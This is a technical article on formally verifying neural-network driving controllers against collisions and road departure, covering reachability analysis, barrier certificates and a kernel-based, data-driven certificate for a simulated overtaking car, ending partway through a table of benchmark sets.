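# Formal verification of neural-network driving controllers against collisions and road departure

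## What is being proved when a driving controller is verified

A neural-network driving controller is a program that takes measurements such as a car's position and heading and outputs a steering or acceleration command. Its behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights set by training, which an engineer cannot check by reading them. Formal verification tries to determine by mathematical proof whether the controller, combined with a model of the car, keeps the car out of states that represent a collision or road departure. The controlled car is called the ego vehicle. The controller and vehicle form a closed loop because each command changes the state from which the controller computes the next one.

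A verification result for a driving controller is a theorem that holds only for what it specifies: a model of how the car moves, the states from which the manoeuvre may start, the states that count as failure, a description of the noise, and a length of time. Much of the difference between published results lies in these five things.

### Why tests, and checks of the network alone, fall short

Engineers usually test a controller by picking a starting state, simulating the closed loop and checking for a collision. Each run shows only what happens from that state under one sequence of noise. The possible starting states form a continuous set, so infinitely many untested positions lie between any two tested ones. Even when two positions are very close together, a neural controller can switch from steering left to steering right between them.

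Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the run many times from one start, gives a good estimate of the chance of collision from that start. Casablanca, Schön and colleagues (2025) point out in *LUCID*, which introduces a verification tool of that name, that such estimates do not carry over to a whole set of starts. Drawing the starts at random as well gives an average over the set, and the average chance of collision can be low even when starts in one small part of the set lead to a collision with another vehicle.

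Simulations from random starting states can miss failures, as an example from aviation shows. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from an intruder. They ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude. Each batch found about 17 near-collisions, and across all 150 million runs the fastest advised aircraft in a near-collision was flying at 452 feet per second. Their search, which works backwards from the collision states, found a failure at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, random simulation found even fewer failures, roughly one in every 20 million runs.

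One proposed remedy is to credit each tested scenario with a small volume around it and to test until the volumes fill the space. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) builds a coverage measure on this idea. However, this credit is justified only if nearby scenarios have similar outcomes, which is in doubt. The survey rates formal methods higher than testing on coverage, but lower than both simulation and road tests on the realism of their models.

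Many verification tools prove only that a network's outputs meet some condition whenever its inputs meet another, which is narrower than proving the absence of collisions. Specialists call this open-loop verification. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives the typical driving-like case, in which the inputs describe an agent close to an obstacle and the property to prove is that the network never chooses a particular action there. A closed-loop problem might instead require the network to hold a car at a safe distance over some length of time, as in the example from *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

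An open-loop property can hold while the vehicle still crashes, because it covers only a single execution of the network, not the motion that follows. One well-known property for the aircraft networks requires a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and closing. Bak and Tran found an encounter in which the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back toward that path. Both failures occurred with perfect sensing and an aircraft that executed turns instantly and exactly.

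### A car and three sets

The simplest useful model of a car has three state variables: position along the road x, position across the road y, and heading φ. Writing a prime for the value one time step later, Δ for the length of the step, v for a fixed speed and u for the steering command, the model is

x′ = x + Δ·v·cos φ + w₁

y′ = y + Δ·v·sin φ + w₂

φ′ = φ + Δ·u + w₃

where the three w terms are noise. Roboticists call this a Dubins car. The car moves in the direction in which it points, and the steering command acts directly as a rate of turn. The equations contain no mass, no tyre grip and no delay in the steering column, so a proof about them is silent on skidding.

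Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, use this model for a car that overtakes a slower vehicle. The manoeuvre needs three sets of states:

- The initial set is a patch of road behind the slower vehicle, together with a range of headings. A proof has to cover every combination of position and heading in it.
- The unsafe set consists of a region around the slower vehicle and strips along the sides of the road. Since the model shrinks the ego vehicle to a point, whoever draws these regions has to enlarge them by the car's own dimensions.
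- The target set is a stretch of road ahead of the slower vehicle, which the car must reach for the overtaking to count as complete.

Measuring x relative to the slower vehicle keeps the unsafe set around that vehicle fixed, although the general definition in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also allows an unsafe set that changes from step to step. That definition is a reach-avoid property, which has two parts. The avoid part requires that no trajectory from the initial set touches the unsafe set at any step up to the horizon, the number of steps that the guarantee covers. The reach part requires that for every start there is some step at which the car is inside the target set, whatever the noise has been. The avoid part alone is a much weaker description of overtaking, because a car that stayed behind the slower vehicle forever would satisfy it.

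A discrete-time model represents the car's state only at the ends of steps, so a proof could miss a car that clips the corner of an unsafe region halfway through a step. Bak and Tran, who checked for collisions once a second, note that one can close this gap by suitably enlarging the sets before the analysis. Readers of a driving result may want to check whether it does this.

### Noise, and what kind of answer it permits

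Noise can enter the closed loop at three places. Let z be the whole state (x, y, φ), π the network, and f the noise-free motion. Then

z′ = f(z, π(z + s) + a) + w.

Here s is sensor noise, the difference between the true state and what the controller receives; a is actuation noise, the difference between the commanded and executed steering; and w is process noise, a disturbance such as a gust or bump that acts on the motion itself.

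In the Dubins model, actuation noise on the steering adds Δ·a to the heading, so one can include it in w₃ and treat it as process noise. Sensor noise is harder to include because it passes through the network first, and where the network's output changes steeply, a few centimetres of error in position may become a large error in steering. A result that allows only for process noise therefore leaves out a difficulty that every real car has. The overtaking model of Schön and colleagues has this limitation, since the disturbance acts on the motion while the controller receives the exact state. Bak and Tran left out all three kinds of noise, arguing that a system should at least be safe under ideal conditions. That reasoning suits a search for failures, because a collision under ideal conditions is a problem however the real sensors behave, but a proof of safety under those conditions is less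 reassuring.

The form of the theorem depends more on whether the noise is bounded than on how large it is. If each disturbance stays within known bounds, say at most ten centimetres sideways per step, then the controller is safe exactly when no combination of starting state and permitted disturbances leads into the unsafe set. Proving this requires no probabilities, and the proof covers even a wind that pushes the same way at every step, provided each push stays within the bounds.

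Gaussian noise is unbounded, so from any state a single step can in principle throw the car into the unsafe set, although very large disturbances are very improbable. Failure is therefore possible under every controller, and, as Casablanca and colleagues put it, the probability of safety is in general below one. That probability depends on the starting state, and the proof must establish a lower bound that holds for all starting states. The true probability may be far higher than this certified bound.

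The probabilistic answer also needs more assumptions. Deriving it usually requires assuming that the disturbance at each step is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. That may be reasonable for vibration, but it is doubtful for a cross-wind because a cross-wind lasts for many steps.

### Three kinds of proof

The most direct method computes the reachable set at each step, which contains every state that the closed loop can occupy at that step. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, describe the procedure for a car with a neural emergency brake. It starts with the set of current states, computes the set of commands that the network can issue over it, passes both through the car model to get the next set of states, and repeats up to the horizon. Exact sets soon become unmanageable, so tools enclose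 them in larger, simpler sets such as boxes. If no enclosure touches the unsafe set, no trajectory does either, so the method is sound, meaning that it never declares a system safe when the model contains a violation. If an enclosure does touch the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of states that no car can reach. The excess grows with each step, partly because a tool that does not track which command belongs to which state will include cases such as a car at the left edge of the lane with the steering meant for the right edge. Tran and colleagues used a representation that keeps states and commands paired, and with it they verified the braking car, which an older method could not do.

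These tools have improved but still soon meet problems they can't verify. Akinwande and colleagues tested six of them on 12 standard problems in September 2026. Of the eight problems whose specifications hold, their own tool certified six, and no tool certified the other two, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking. One of the six uses the same position and heading equations as the car above and adds speed as a fourth variable. On that problem, over 50 steps, their tool took 79 seconds, a competitor, CORA, took 13, and two others reached no verdict.

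An invariant is a set of states that contains the initial set, does not overlap the unsafe set, and contains every possible next state of each state in it. By induction, a car that starts in the initial set never leaves the invariant, however long it drives. Reachability tools can sometimes prove safety for unlimited time too, because if one enclosure fits inside an earlier one, the enclosures up to that point form an invariant. *Vancomycert* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in describing these tools as limited to finite horizons because their approximation errors compound. In general, though, somebody has to find the invariant, and that is the hard part. An open-loop check can also be sufficient when combined with an invariant. If a separate proof shows that all commands within certain limits keep the vehicle inside the invariant, the check only has to verify that the network respects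 those limits. *Vancomycert* describes earlier work that did this for airborne collision avoidance.

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a single number to each state, instead of tracking sets of states. B is low on the initial set and high on the unsafe set, and the proof must show that B rises by at most a small amount per step on average. Only one step needs analysis, though for every state at once, so enclosures do not accumulate from step to step. Because the condition concerns an average, it can accommodate Gaussian noise. The candidate function may come from a person, an optimiser or, as in the LUCID tool, sampled transitions of the system. It must then be checked separately, and engineers have begun to do this with software written for open-loop verification. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to do so.

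### From a barrier to a probability

For a controller that is already fixed, Schön and colleagues require a function B that is nowhere negative, a number η (eta) between 0 and 1 (1 excluded), and a number c of at least 0, such that

(a) B(z) ≤ η for every z in the initial set;

(b) B(z) ≥ 1 for every z in the unsafe set;

(c) E[B(z′)] − B(z) ≤ c for every state z, where E is the average over the noise in one step.

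For a horizon of T steps it follows that

probability of safety ≥ 1 − (η + cT),

a result that they credit to Harold Kushner's work of 1967.

To bound the probability of failure over T steps, we treat a car that enters the unsafe set as frozen at the state where it entered. By (a), B is at most η at the start. By (c), the average of B over all the random outcomes rises by at most c at each step in which the car is still moving, and it does not change once the car is frozen, so after T steps it is at most η + cT. Each outcome that ended in failure is frozen at an unsafe state, where B is at least 1 by (b), and the other outcomes contribute zero or more because B is never negative. The average is therefore at least the probability of failure, so the probability of failure is at most η + cT.

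The term cT grows with the horizon T, so a guarantee with positive c weakens over longer horizons and guarantees nothing once η + cT reaches 1. If c is zero, Schön and colleagues note, the bound holds for unlimited time. None of the three conditions involves the target set, so a barrier of this type bounds the chance of a collision or road departure within T steps but does not establish whether the car ever gets past the slower vehicle.

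### One dimension, worked by hand

Casablanca and colleagues illustrate their tool on a system with one state variable:

x′ = 0.5x + w,

where w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.01, hence a standard deviation of 0.1. One may picture x as a car's sideways offset from the middle of its lane, which the steering halves at every step while gusts add to it. The start lies anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, an offset of 0.9 or more in either direction is unsafe, and the horizon is T = 15.

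An obvious candidate for a barrier is the squared offset, scaled so that it equals 1 at the unsafe boundary: B(x) = x²/0.81. Condition (b) then holds by construction. On the initial set x² is at most 0.25, so η = 0.25/0.81, about 0.309. For condition (c), the average of (0.5x + w)² is 0.25x² + 0.01, because the cross term averages to zero. The average change in B is therefore

(0.25x² + 0.01 − x²)/0.81 = (0.01 − 0.75x²)/0.81,

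which is largest at x = 0. That gives c = 0.01/0.81, about 0.0123. The bound is 1 − (0.309 + 15 × 0.0123), or about 51%.

The car is much safer than the 51% figure suggests. The riskiest step is the first one from x = 0.5, when the average next offset is 0.25 and the boundary is 6.5 standard deviations further out. Adding up the chances over all 15 steps gives a probability of failure below one in ten billion. Nearly all of the missing 49% comes from the choice of B, and raising the power alone recovers most of it.

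| Barrier | η | c | Certified lower bound, T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x/0.9)² | 0.309 | 0.0123 | 51% |
| (x/0.9)⁴ | 0.095 | 0.00055 | 90% |
| (x/0.9)⁶ | 0.029 | 0.000064 | 97% |
| LUCID's barrier, from Casablanca and colleagues | 0.006 | 0.004 | 93.07% |

The first three rows use the same car, noise and starting states. The bound depends on the barrier certificate as well as the system, so a low bound could come from a dangerous controller or from a certificate too crude to prove a higher one. Casablanca and colleagues warn that the formula can be overly conservative.

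LUCID's result in the last row falls between those of two hand-made polynomials, which is respectable because LUCID builds its barrier from sines and cosines and works from sampled transitions without the equation. However, the samples may not have had the stated noise. The two transitions printed in the paper's example file both lie within 0.005 of 0.5x, which would happen about once in 600 times if the standard deviation were 0.1. If it was actually 0.01, the squared barrier would give 69% instead of 51%, and 69% would be the fairer figure to compare with 93.07%.

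Bounded noise allows a stronger guarantee for the same system. Suppose that w always stays below 0.45 in size. If the offset is below 0.9, half of it is below 0.45, so the next offset is also below 0.9. The safe region is then an invariant, so a car that starts there stays there indefinitely. Gaussian noise exceeds the 0.45 limit about seven times in a million draws. Over 15 steps the chance of at least one such draw is about one in ten thousand, so this argument certifies 99.99%, more than any barrier in the table. Its guarantee also weakens much more slowly. At 56 steps the squared barrier certifies nothing, while the invariant argument, with the same allowance for large draws, still certifies 99.96%. No argument can remove the decline altogether, because with Gaussian noise this car eventually leaves the safe region with probability one.

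## How the overtaking car is certified from sampled data

Schön and colleagues use the overtaking car's equations of motion only to generate a table of sampled transitions, each recording a state of the car and its state one time step later. From that table they compute a barrier certificate and a lower bound on the probability of safety. An engineer could therefore apply the same procedure to a driving simulator that is too complicated to analyse directly. But the method needs several assumptions about the data and the smoothness of the closed loop, some of which are hard to check.

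### The overtaking scenario

The car follows the Dubins equations given earlier, with a time step Δ of 0.5 and a fixed speed v of 1. The noise terms w₁, w₂ and w₃ are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviations of 0.01 for each position coordinate and 0.001 for the heading. These disturbances are small. The car covers half a unit of length per step, so the position noise is about 2% of the distance travelled, and the heading noise is about 0.06 degrees.

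The steering command u comes from a neural network with two layers of 200 neurons, or roughly 41,000 weights. Schön and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a reward. They trained it to keep away from the sides of the road, to pass the leading vehicle without hitting it, and to reach a target set ahead of it. The certificate covers only the first two of these aims.

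The model's equations are exact only if the leading vehicle is standing still, which limits how closely the model resembles a real overtaking manoeuvre. The coordinates x and y give the ego vehicle's position relative to the leading vehicle, so if the leading vehicle moved at speed v_L, the equation for x would need an extra term, −0.5·v_L. Treating the speed of 1 as the difference between the two vehicles' speeds does not solve this, because the ego vehicle's sideways motion depends on its full speed.

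The other feature is the steering. The network can output any u between −π and π. Schön and colleagues call u a steering angle, but in the equations it acts as a rate of turn, so the car can turn through 90 degrees in a single step. If the unit of time is a second, no road car could turn that fast. With a turning radius of five metres, it would have to travel at about 16 metres per second, and its tyres would have to supply a sideways acceleration of about five times gravity.

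### Sampling the closed loop as a black box

To build the table, Schön and colleagues draw 1,000 states independently and uniformly from the whole modelled region, a box in x, y and φ. From each state zᵢ, they let the network steer for one step and record the resulting state zᵢ⁺.

Casablanca and colleagues treat the network and the car as one black box that turns a state into a random next state. They do this because carrying an open-loop result over to the whole vehicle requires a model of the closed loop that includes its uncertainty, and engineers rarely have one. The size of the network does not affect the difficulty of the proof, since a network a thousand times larger would produce a table of the same size. The difficulty depends on how abruptly the next state changes as the current state varies.

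The black-box approach assumes that the state contains everything that affects the probabilities of the next state. That assumption would fail for a controller with memory, or for a leading vehicle whose driver speeds up after noticing the overtaking car. It would also fail for a wind that lasts several steps, unless the state included the wind.

The method also assumes full observability, meaning that the table contains true states. The network's position input and the steering could still be noisy, as long as each error were drawn afresh at every step. The next state would still depend only on the current true state and on chance, so the samples would include the effect of both errors and the rest of the method would stay the same. The overtaking example has only process noise, but independent sensor and actuation noise would be easy to add in a simulator. Sensor errors that persist from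 step to step, such as a satellite position that stays half a metre off, would still cause trouble, as would errors in the recorded states themselves.

In practice, these samples have to come from a simulator. The barrier's growth condition must hold at every state in the region, including those just before a crash, so the table needs transitions from such states. On a real road, somebody would have to place the car a few inches from the other vehicle's bumper, point it in a random direction and let the network drive for half a second. Some of the uniformly drawn states even lie inside the region that represents the other vehicle, where a simulated car can start but a real one can't. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, that independent samples typically each require a separate run of the system. This is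 slow, costly and disruptive on real equipment, so methods that need such samples mainly suit simulators. A certificate from simulated data therefore applies to the simulator, and its relevance to a real car depends on how similar the two are.

Recordings of ordinary driving would remove the need for a simulator, but they violate the independence assumption because consecutive states in a drive resemble each other. Schön and colleagues say their guarantees can still hold if the number of samples is replaced by a smaller effective sample size that accounts for this dependence, but they leave the required inequalities to other work. Ordinary driving also contains hardly any transitions from states close to a collision, and this correction would not fix that.

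### Estimating the barrier's next value

The growth condition on a barrier B constrains E[B(z′)], the average value of B one step after the state z. If the equations are unknown, this average has to come from the data. Repeated simulation would give the average for only one z at a time, and the table almost surely contains no transition that starts exactly at a given z.

A conditional mean embedding solves this by borrowing from nearby samples. It represents the whole distribution of the next state, given the current one, as an element of a space of functions, so that the average of any function in that space becomes a simple product. To use it, one first needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states p and q are. Schön and colleagues use the squared-exponential kernel

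k(p, q) = σ² · exp(−½ · Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/ℓᵢ²),

where the sum runs over the three state variables. The amplitude σ sets the scale, and each lengthscale ℓᵢ sets how far apart two states can be in variable i before they count as unrelated. With N samples, the estimate is

E[B(z′)] ≈ k_N(z)ᵀ · [K + NλI]⁻¹ · B(Z⁺).

Its parts are as follows:

- k_N(z) is a column of N numbers, the similarities between the state z and each of the sampled starting states.
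- K is the N × N table of similarities among the sampled starting states themselves. Inverting it corrects for redundancy, so that ten samples bunched together do not count ten times as much as one sample standing alone.
- λ is a small positive constant, here 0.00001, which multiplies the identity matrix I. It keeps the inversion numerically stable and stops the estimate from following the noise in individual samples too closely.
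- B(Z⁺) is a column with the values of B at the N recorded next states.

The first two factors together give one weight per sample, so the estimate is a weighted sum of the values of B at the recorded next states. The weights depend on z and the starting states but not on B, so one can compute them before choosing a barrier and reuse them for every candidate. This makes the later search for the best barrier efficient.

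As an example, take the lane-offset system from earlier, x′ = 0.5x + w, with the barrier B(x) = (x/0.9)². Suppose the table has only two transitions, from 0 to 0.02 and from 0.4 to 0.17, and the kernel has amplitude 1 and lengthscale 0.4. With λ negligible, the formula gives both samples a weight of 0.549 at x = 0.2, halfway between them. From these two samples, it estimates that B averages 0.020 after one step, fairly close to the true value of 0.025 for noise with standard deviation 0.1.

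At x = −0.9, far from both samples, the weights are 0.121 and −0.068, and the estimated average of B is −0.002. The true value is 0.262, and the average cannot be negative because B never is. The underestimate is dangerous because low values of B stand for safety. With this kernel, the weights shrink towards zero away from the data, and so does the estimate. Unless something corrects for this, a region without samples looks like one from which the car moves to safety.

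As the number of samples grows and λ shrinks, the estimate converges to the true average. Whether 1,000 samples are enough depends on the lengthscales, which in the overtaking run are 0.054 along the road, 0.094 across it and 5.078 for the heading. The heading lengthscale is so large that two states at the same position count as at least 98% similar even when their headings differ by a radian (57 degrees). Yet the car's next sideways position can differ by 0.42 between two such states, which is most of the distance it travels in a step. The formula can still reproduce this dependence on heading by giving nearby samples large weights of opposite sign, but only if several samples lie at nearly the same position.

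### Allowing for error in the estimate

To allow for error in the estimate, Schön and colleagues replace it with an ambiguity set, which contains every conditional mean embedding within a distance ε of the estimated one. They require the growth condition to hold for every member of the set. If the true embedding is in the set, the condition holds for the car's true dynamics.

Checking every member individually would be impossible, but the worst case has a simple upper bound. The average of B under a member of the set is a product between B and that member. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a product by the sizes of its two factors, moving a distance ε away from the estimate changes the average by at most ε·B̄·κ. Here B̄ is an upper bound on the norm of B, a measure of how large and how wiggly B is, and κ equals the kernel's amplitude σ. The growth condition becomes

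(estimate of E[B(z′)]) − B(z) ≤ c − ε·B̄·κ for every state z.

The proof applies the same correction at every state, however many samples the table has nearby, so ε has to be large enough for the most poorly sampled part of the region.

This margin can substantially lower the certified probability. At the state where B is lowest, the average value of B after one step cannot be lower than its current value if the car remains in the modelled region. An accurate estimate therefore shows no decrease, so the tightened condition holds only if c is at least ε·B̄·κ. Over T steps, this reduces the certified probability by at least T·ε·B̄·κ. If a computation returns a smaller c, either the estimate is too low at that state or the car can leave the region from there.

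By the resulting theorem, the probability of safety is at least 1 − (η + cT), with confidence at least 1 − ρ. The probability of safety accounts for noise during the drive, while the confidence accounts for the random sampling used to make the table. If ρ were 0.05 and many engineers each drew a fresh table and repeated the calculation, on average at least 95% of them would get a bound that holds for the system they sampled.

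This holds only if ε is a valid radius for the chosen ρ, which is the weakest point in the argument. Known formulas relate ε, ρ and the number of samples, but Schön and colleagues describe them as excessively conservative in practice and say that people often choose the radius by hand or calibrate it by resampling the data. In their own experiments, they set ε to a range of values and report the effect, but they don't state the confidence level for each value. A reader therefore cannot tell how much confidence the overtaking certificate deserves, even though the theorem is sound.

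The radius could also allow for differences between the simulator and the real car. If the real car's embedding still lay within ε of the estimate, the certificate would hold for the real car as well. Schön and colleagues describe the larger set as protection against behaviour outside the sampled distribution. To rely on that protection, somebody would have to measure the distance between the real car's embedding and the simulator's.

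The theorem also assumes that the true embedding belongs to the chosen function space. Schön and colleagues call this assumption standard and stress that it can be very general, since functions in the space can approximate any smooth behaviour arbitrarily closely. But the theorem needs the space to contain the embedding itself, and a close approximation is not enough. Casablanca and colleagues overstate the case when they write that this kernel's space encompasses all smooth functions, since the space contains no nonzero polynomials.

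Neural controllers can also fall outside the squared-exponential space, whose functions have no kinks. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the steering has kinks where a unit switches on. The overtaking model adds noise after the steering, so averaging over the noise does not smooth these kinks away. If the overtaking network uses ReLU units, the assumption is strictly false for it, though a function in the space may still be a close approximation.

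### Writing the barrier as a sum of waves

The remaining task is to find a barrier B that satisfies the conditions and gives the best bound. In its general form this is very hard, because B could be any function in an infinite-dimensional space and each condition must hold at infinitely many states. Schön and colleagues first tried general-purpose software on a minimal example. They used dReal, which decides whether a set of nonlinear formulas has a solution, and several global optimisers that repeatedly split the search region into pieces. None produced a result in a reasonable time.

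Their solution is to restrict B to a finite Fourier series, a sum of sine and cosine waves across the state space:

B(z) = α₀ + Σⱼ [αⱼ·cos(ωⱼᵀP(z)) + βⱼ·sin(ωⱼᵀP(z))], with j running from 1 to M.

The function P rescales the modelled region to a unit cube. Each ωⱼ lists three frequencies, one for each state variable, which together determine the direction and spacing of a wave. The frequencies are set beforehand, so only the amplitudes α and β remain to be found. For the overtaking car, M is 124, so there are 249 amplitudes.

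The kernel determines which waves the series uses. It is a mixture of waves of all frequencies, weighted by a bell curve centred on zero. The series leaves out frequencies more than three standard deviations from zero, which have little weight. The usual alternative is to build B from bumps centred at points in the state space, but the number of bumps needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Schön and colleagues compare the saving to that of the JPEG image format, which stores a picture as a sum of waves.

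They put the estimator into the same form. Let b be the list of amplitudes, suitably scaled, and ψ(z) the list of wave values at z, so that B(z) = ψ(z)ᵀb. They use a fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm for splitting data into waves, to compute a square matrix H such that the estimated average of B after one step is approximately ψ(z)ᵀHb. They compute H once at the start, and the 1,000 samples affect the problem only through it. Both B and its estimated average after one step are linear in b, so doubling every amplitude doubles both.

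### From infinitely many conditions to a linear program

Each condition still has to hold at every state in some region. A finite sum of waves cannot rise and fall faster than its highest frequency allows, so its values on a sufficiently fine lattice of points bound its values in between.

Schön and colleagues use a precise version of this fact. Suppose that the highest frequency is f, counted in full cycles across the domain on which the waves repeat, that the lattice has Q points along each side, and that there are n state variables. The lattice must have at least 2f + 1 points per side. If the values of B at the lattice points have midpoint m and half-range r, then everywhere in the domain

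m − C·r ≤ B(z) ≤ m + C·r, where C = (1 − 2f/Q)^(−n/2).

The lattice for the overtaking car has 70 points per side, or 343,000 in all. If the highest frequency is 4, for example, C is 1.20. If B ranges from 0 to 1 on the lattice, it stays between −0.1 and 1.1 everywhere else, so a condition must hold on the lattice with a margin of about 0.1 to guarantee that it holds at every state. With 140 points per side, C falls to 1.09 and the required margin to about 0.05, but the lattice has 2.7 million points.

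The initial and unsafe sets need a correction because each covers only part of the domain. Between two lattice points near the edge of the initial set, the value of B also depends on lattice points outside the set, where B may be much higher. Schön and colleagues correct for this influence and reduce it by enlarging each set by 3% before the calculation. The correction requires the largest value of a certain sum over the set. They suggest finding it with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of trial points around in search of a maximum. This method usually finds a good answer but is not guaranteed to find the maximum. If it missed the maximum, the margin would be slightly too small, so a strictly sound certificate would need a guaranteed upper bound on the sum.

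What remains is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and all the conditions are linear in the unknowns. Leaving out the lattice margins, it reads:

minimise η + cT over b, η and c, subject to

ψ(z)ᵀb ≤ η at lattice points in the initial set,

ψ(z)ᵀb ≥ 1 at lattice points in the unsafe set,

ψ(z)ᵀ(Hb − b) ≤ c − ε·B̄·κ at all lattice points in the region,

ψ(z)ᵀb ≥ 0 at all lattice points in the region,

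with c at least 0 and η between 0 and 1. Minimising η + cT maximises the certified lower bound directly. Computers solve linear programs with hundreds of thousands of conditions routinely, and Schön and colleagues use Gurobi, a commercial solver. The solver decides how to trade a lower value on the initial set against slower growth per step.

The norm of B, which here is the length of the vector b, is not linear in b, so one has to choose the bound B̄ before solving (6.1 in the overtaking run) and check afterwards that the solution's norm does not exceed it. If it does, the certificate is invalid, and one has to try again with a larger B̄. This also increases the margin ε·B̄·κ, which can force the solver towards a barrier with a still larger norm.

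### Other ways to learn a barrier from data

The method extends a 2024 conference paper by the same three researchers, *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates and Conditional Mean Embeddings*. The earlier method already used conditional mean embeddings and an ambiguity set, but its barriers were polynomials. It found them with sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squared polynomials. This also required the estimator to be polynomial in the current state. Schön and colleagues now describe this as a restriction to dynamics that depend polynomially on the state. That description is more accurate than the 2024 abstract's claim that the approach lifts the need for restrictive assumptions on the dynamics. The overtaking car does not meet the restriction because its motion involves sines,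 cosines and a neural network.

A polynomial barrier would also make the margin ε·B̄·κ infinite, because its norm is infinite in the squared-exponential space, which contains no polynomials. The 2024 method therefore found a polynomial that satisfied slightly stricter conditions than necessary, fitted a smooth approximation to it, and computed the norm of the approximation. A Fourier barrier has a finite norm, so the newer method needs none of these steps.

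A different line of work relies on Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If an engineer knows such a limit and has checked a condition with some margin at one state, the condition must also hold at all states within a certain distance. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, build a method on this principle. They estimate the average next value of the barrier by running the system repeatedly from the same state and taking the mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a mean strays far from its expected value, then gives the number of repetitions required:

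repetitions ≥ M̂/(δ²·β),

where M̂ bounds the variance of the barrier's next value, δ is the error to be tolerated and β is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of runs.

According to the 2024 conference paper, the method of Salamati and colleagues needs 3,000 runs from every sampled state of a lane-keeping car. That is three times as many as the overtaking example uses in total. The sampled states must also lie close together. Samari and colleagues explain that Lipschitz-based methods typically cover the state space with a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 cells per side, a car model with three variables would need a million cells and, at 3,000 runs per cell, three billion runs.

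Conditional mean embeddings need far fewer samples because they assume more about how samples relate to each other. Schön and colleagues criticise the Lipschitz approach for treating constants as known when the dynamics are supposedly unknown, and they doubt that anyone can justify this rigorously. The criticism is fair for a truly opaque system, but it also applies to their own method, which needs a valid radius ε and a function space that contains the unknown dynamics. For a driving controller, a Lipschitz constant may be easier to defend than ε. An engineer who has the network's weights can compute an upper limit on how steeply its steering varies, and physical limits on speed and turning provide much of the rest, whereas ε has no comparable physical meaning.

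Both approaches train the controller first and certify it afterwards. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) combines training and certification. Its algorithm learns the controller and a barrier, again represented with conditional mean embeddings, during the same exploration. It uses the current barrier to identify safety violations, and the probabilistic guarantee improves as exploration continues. This makes use of the training data, but those data are not independent, uniform samples, because a learning agent visits states in sequence and returns to some regions far more often than others.

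### Open problems

Keeping only a finite number of waves introduces an error. Schön and colleagues compare its effect on the estimator to that of a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual variation and removes sharp changes. They cite a result that the error shrinks exponentially as the number of waves grows, but they leave open how large it is in a given case and how best to choose the frequencies. The linear program has no separate term for this error, so the proof covers it only if ε happens to be large enough.

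Sharp changes can matter a great deal when a car has to get round an obstacle. A network might pass the leading vehicle on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others. Its output varies continuously, so between the two groups there must be a thin band of positions from which it steers nearly straight ahead. The low-pass filter would blur this band into its surroundings, and a table of 1,000 random samples might contain no transition that starts inside it.

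In the overtaking example one could measure the combined effect of sampling and truncation, because the equations are known. The average of a wave under Gaussian noise is the same wave with a smaller amplitude, so the true average next value of a Fourier barrier is

E[B(z′)] = α₀ + Σⱼ sⱼ·[αⱼ·cos(ωⱼᵀP(m(z))) + βⱼ·sin(ωⱼᵀP(m(z)))],

where m(z) is the next state without noise and sⱼ is a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the noise and the frequencies. Software for verifying networks could then try to check the growth condition over the whole region without using any samples. Schön and colleagues do not report such a check. It would show whether the barrier learned from data is a valid barrier for the car that produced the data.

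The other open problems they list concern precision and scale. They want sharper values of ε at high confidence and less conservative bounds. The Fourier series avoids an exponential number of bumps, but the lattice still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the fast Fourier transform only partly offsets this. Adding the car's speed as a fourth variable would increase a lattice with 70 points per side from 343,000 points to about 24 million. The computation needed to invert the matrix K also grows with the cube of the number of samples, so ten times as many samples would take about a thousand times as much computation.

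The linear program can only verify an existing controller. When the steering command is an unknown, it enters the growth condition nonlinearly through the kernel, and the problem is generally no longer a linear program. If the certified bound for a trained network is too low, the method does not show how to change the network.

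## What the overtaking results do and do not certify

The best certificate for the overtaking car guarantees a probability of about 54% that the car avoids a collision and stays on the road for five time steps. Schön and colleagues report 53.7%, and Casablanca and colleagues, who use the same scenario to benchmark LUCID, report 53.66%. The two figures probably come from one calculation, because the lengthscales, lattice and number of waves are the same and Schön and colleagues ran their experiments in LUCID. But at the speed Schön and colleagues state, the car cannot get near the other vehicle or the road edge in five steps, so the bound would be true for any controller.

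### The benchmark and its result

Casablanca and colleagues define each set as a box, or a union of boxes, in the state variables x, y and φ.

| Set | x | y | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled region | 1 to 90 | −7 to 19 | −π to π |
| Initial set | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Unsafe set: lower road edge | 1 to 90 | −7 to −6 | −π to π |
| Unsafe set: upper road edge | 1 to 90 | 18 to 19 | −π to π |
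| Unsafe set: other vehicle | 40 to 45 | −6 to 6 | −π to π |

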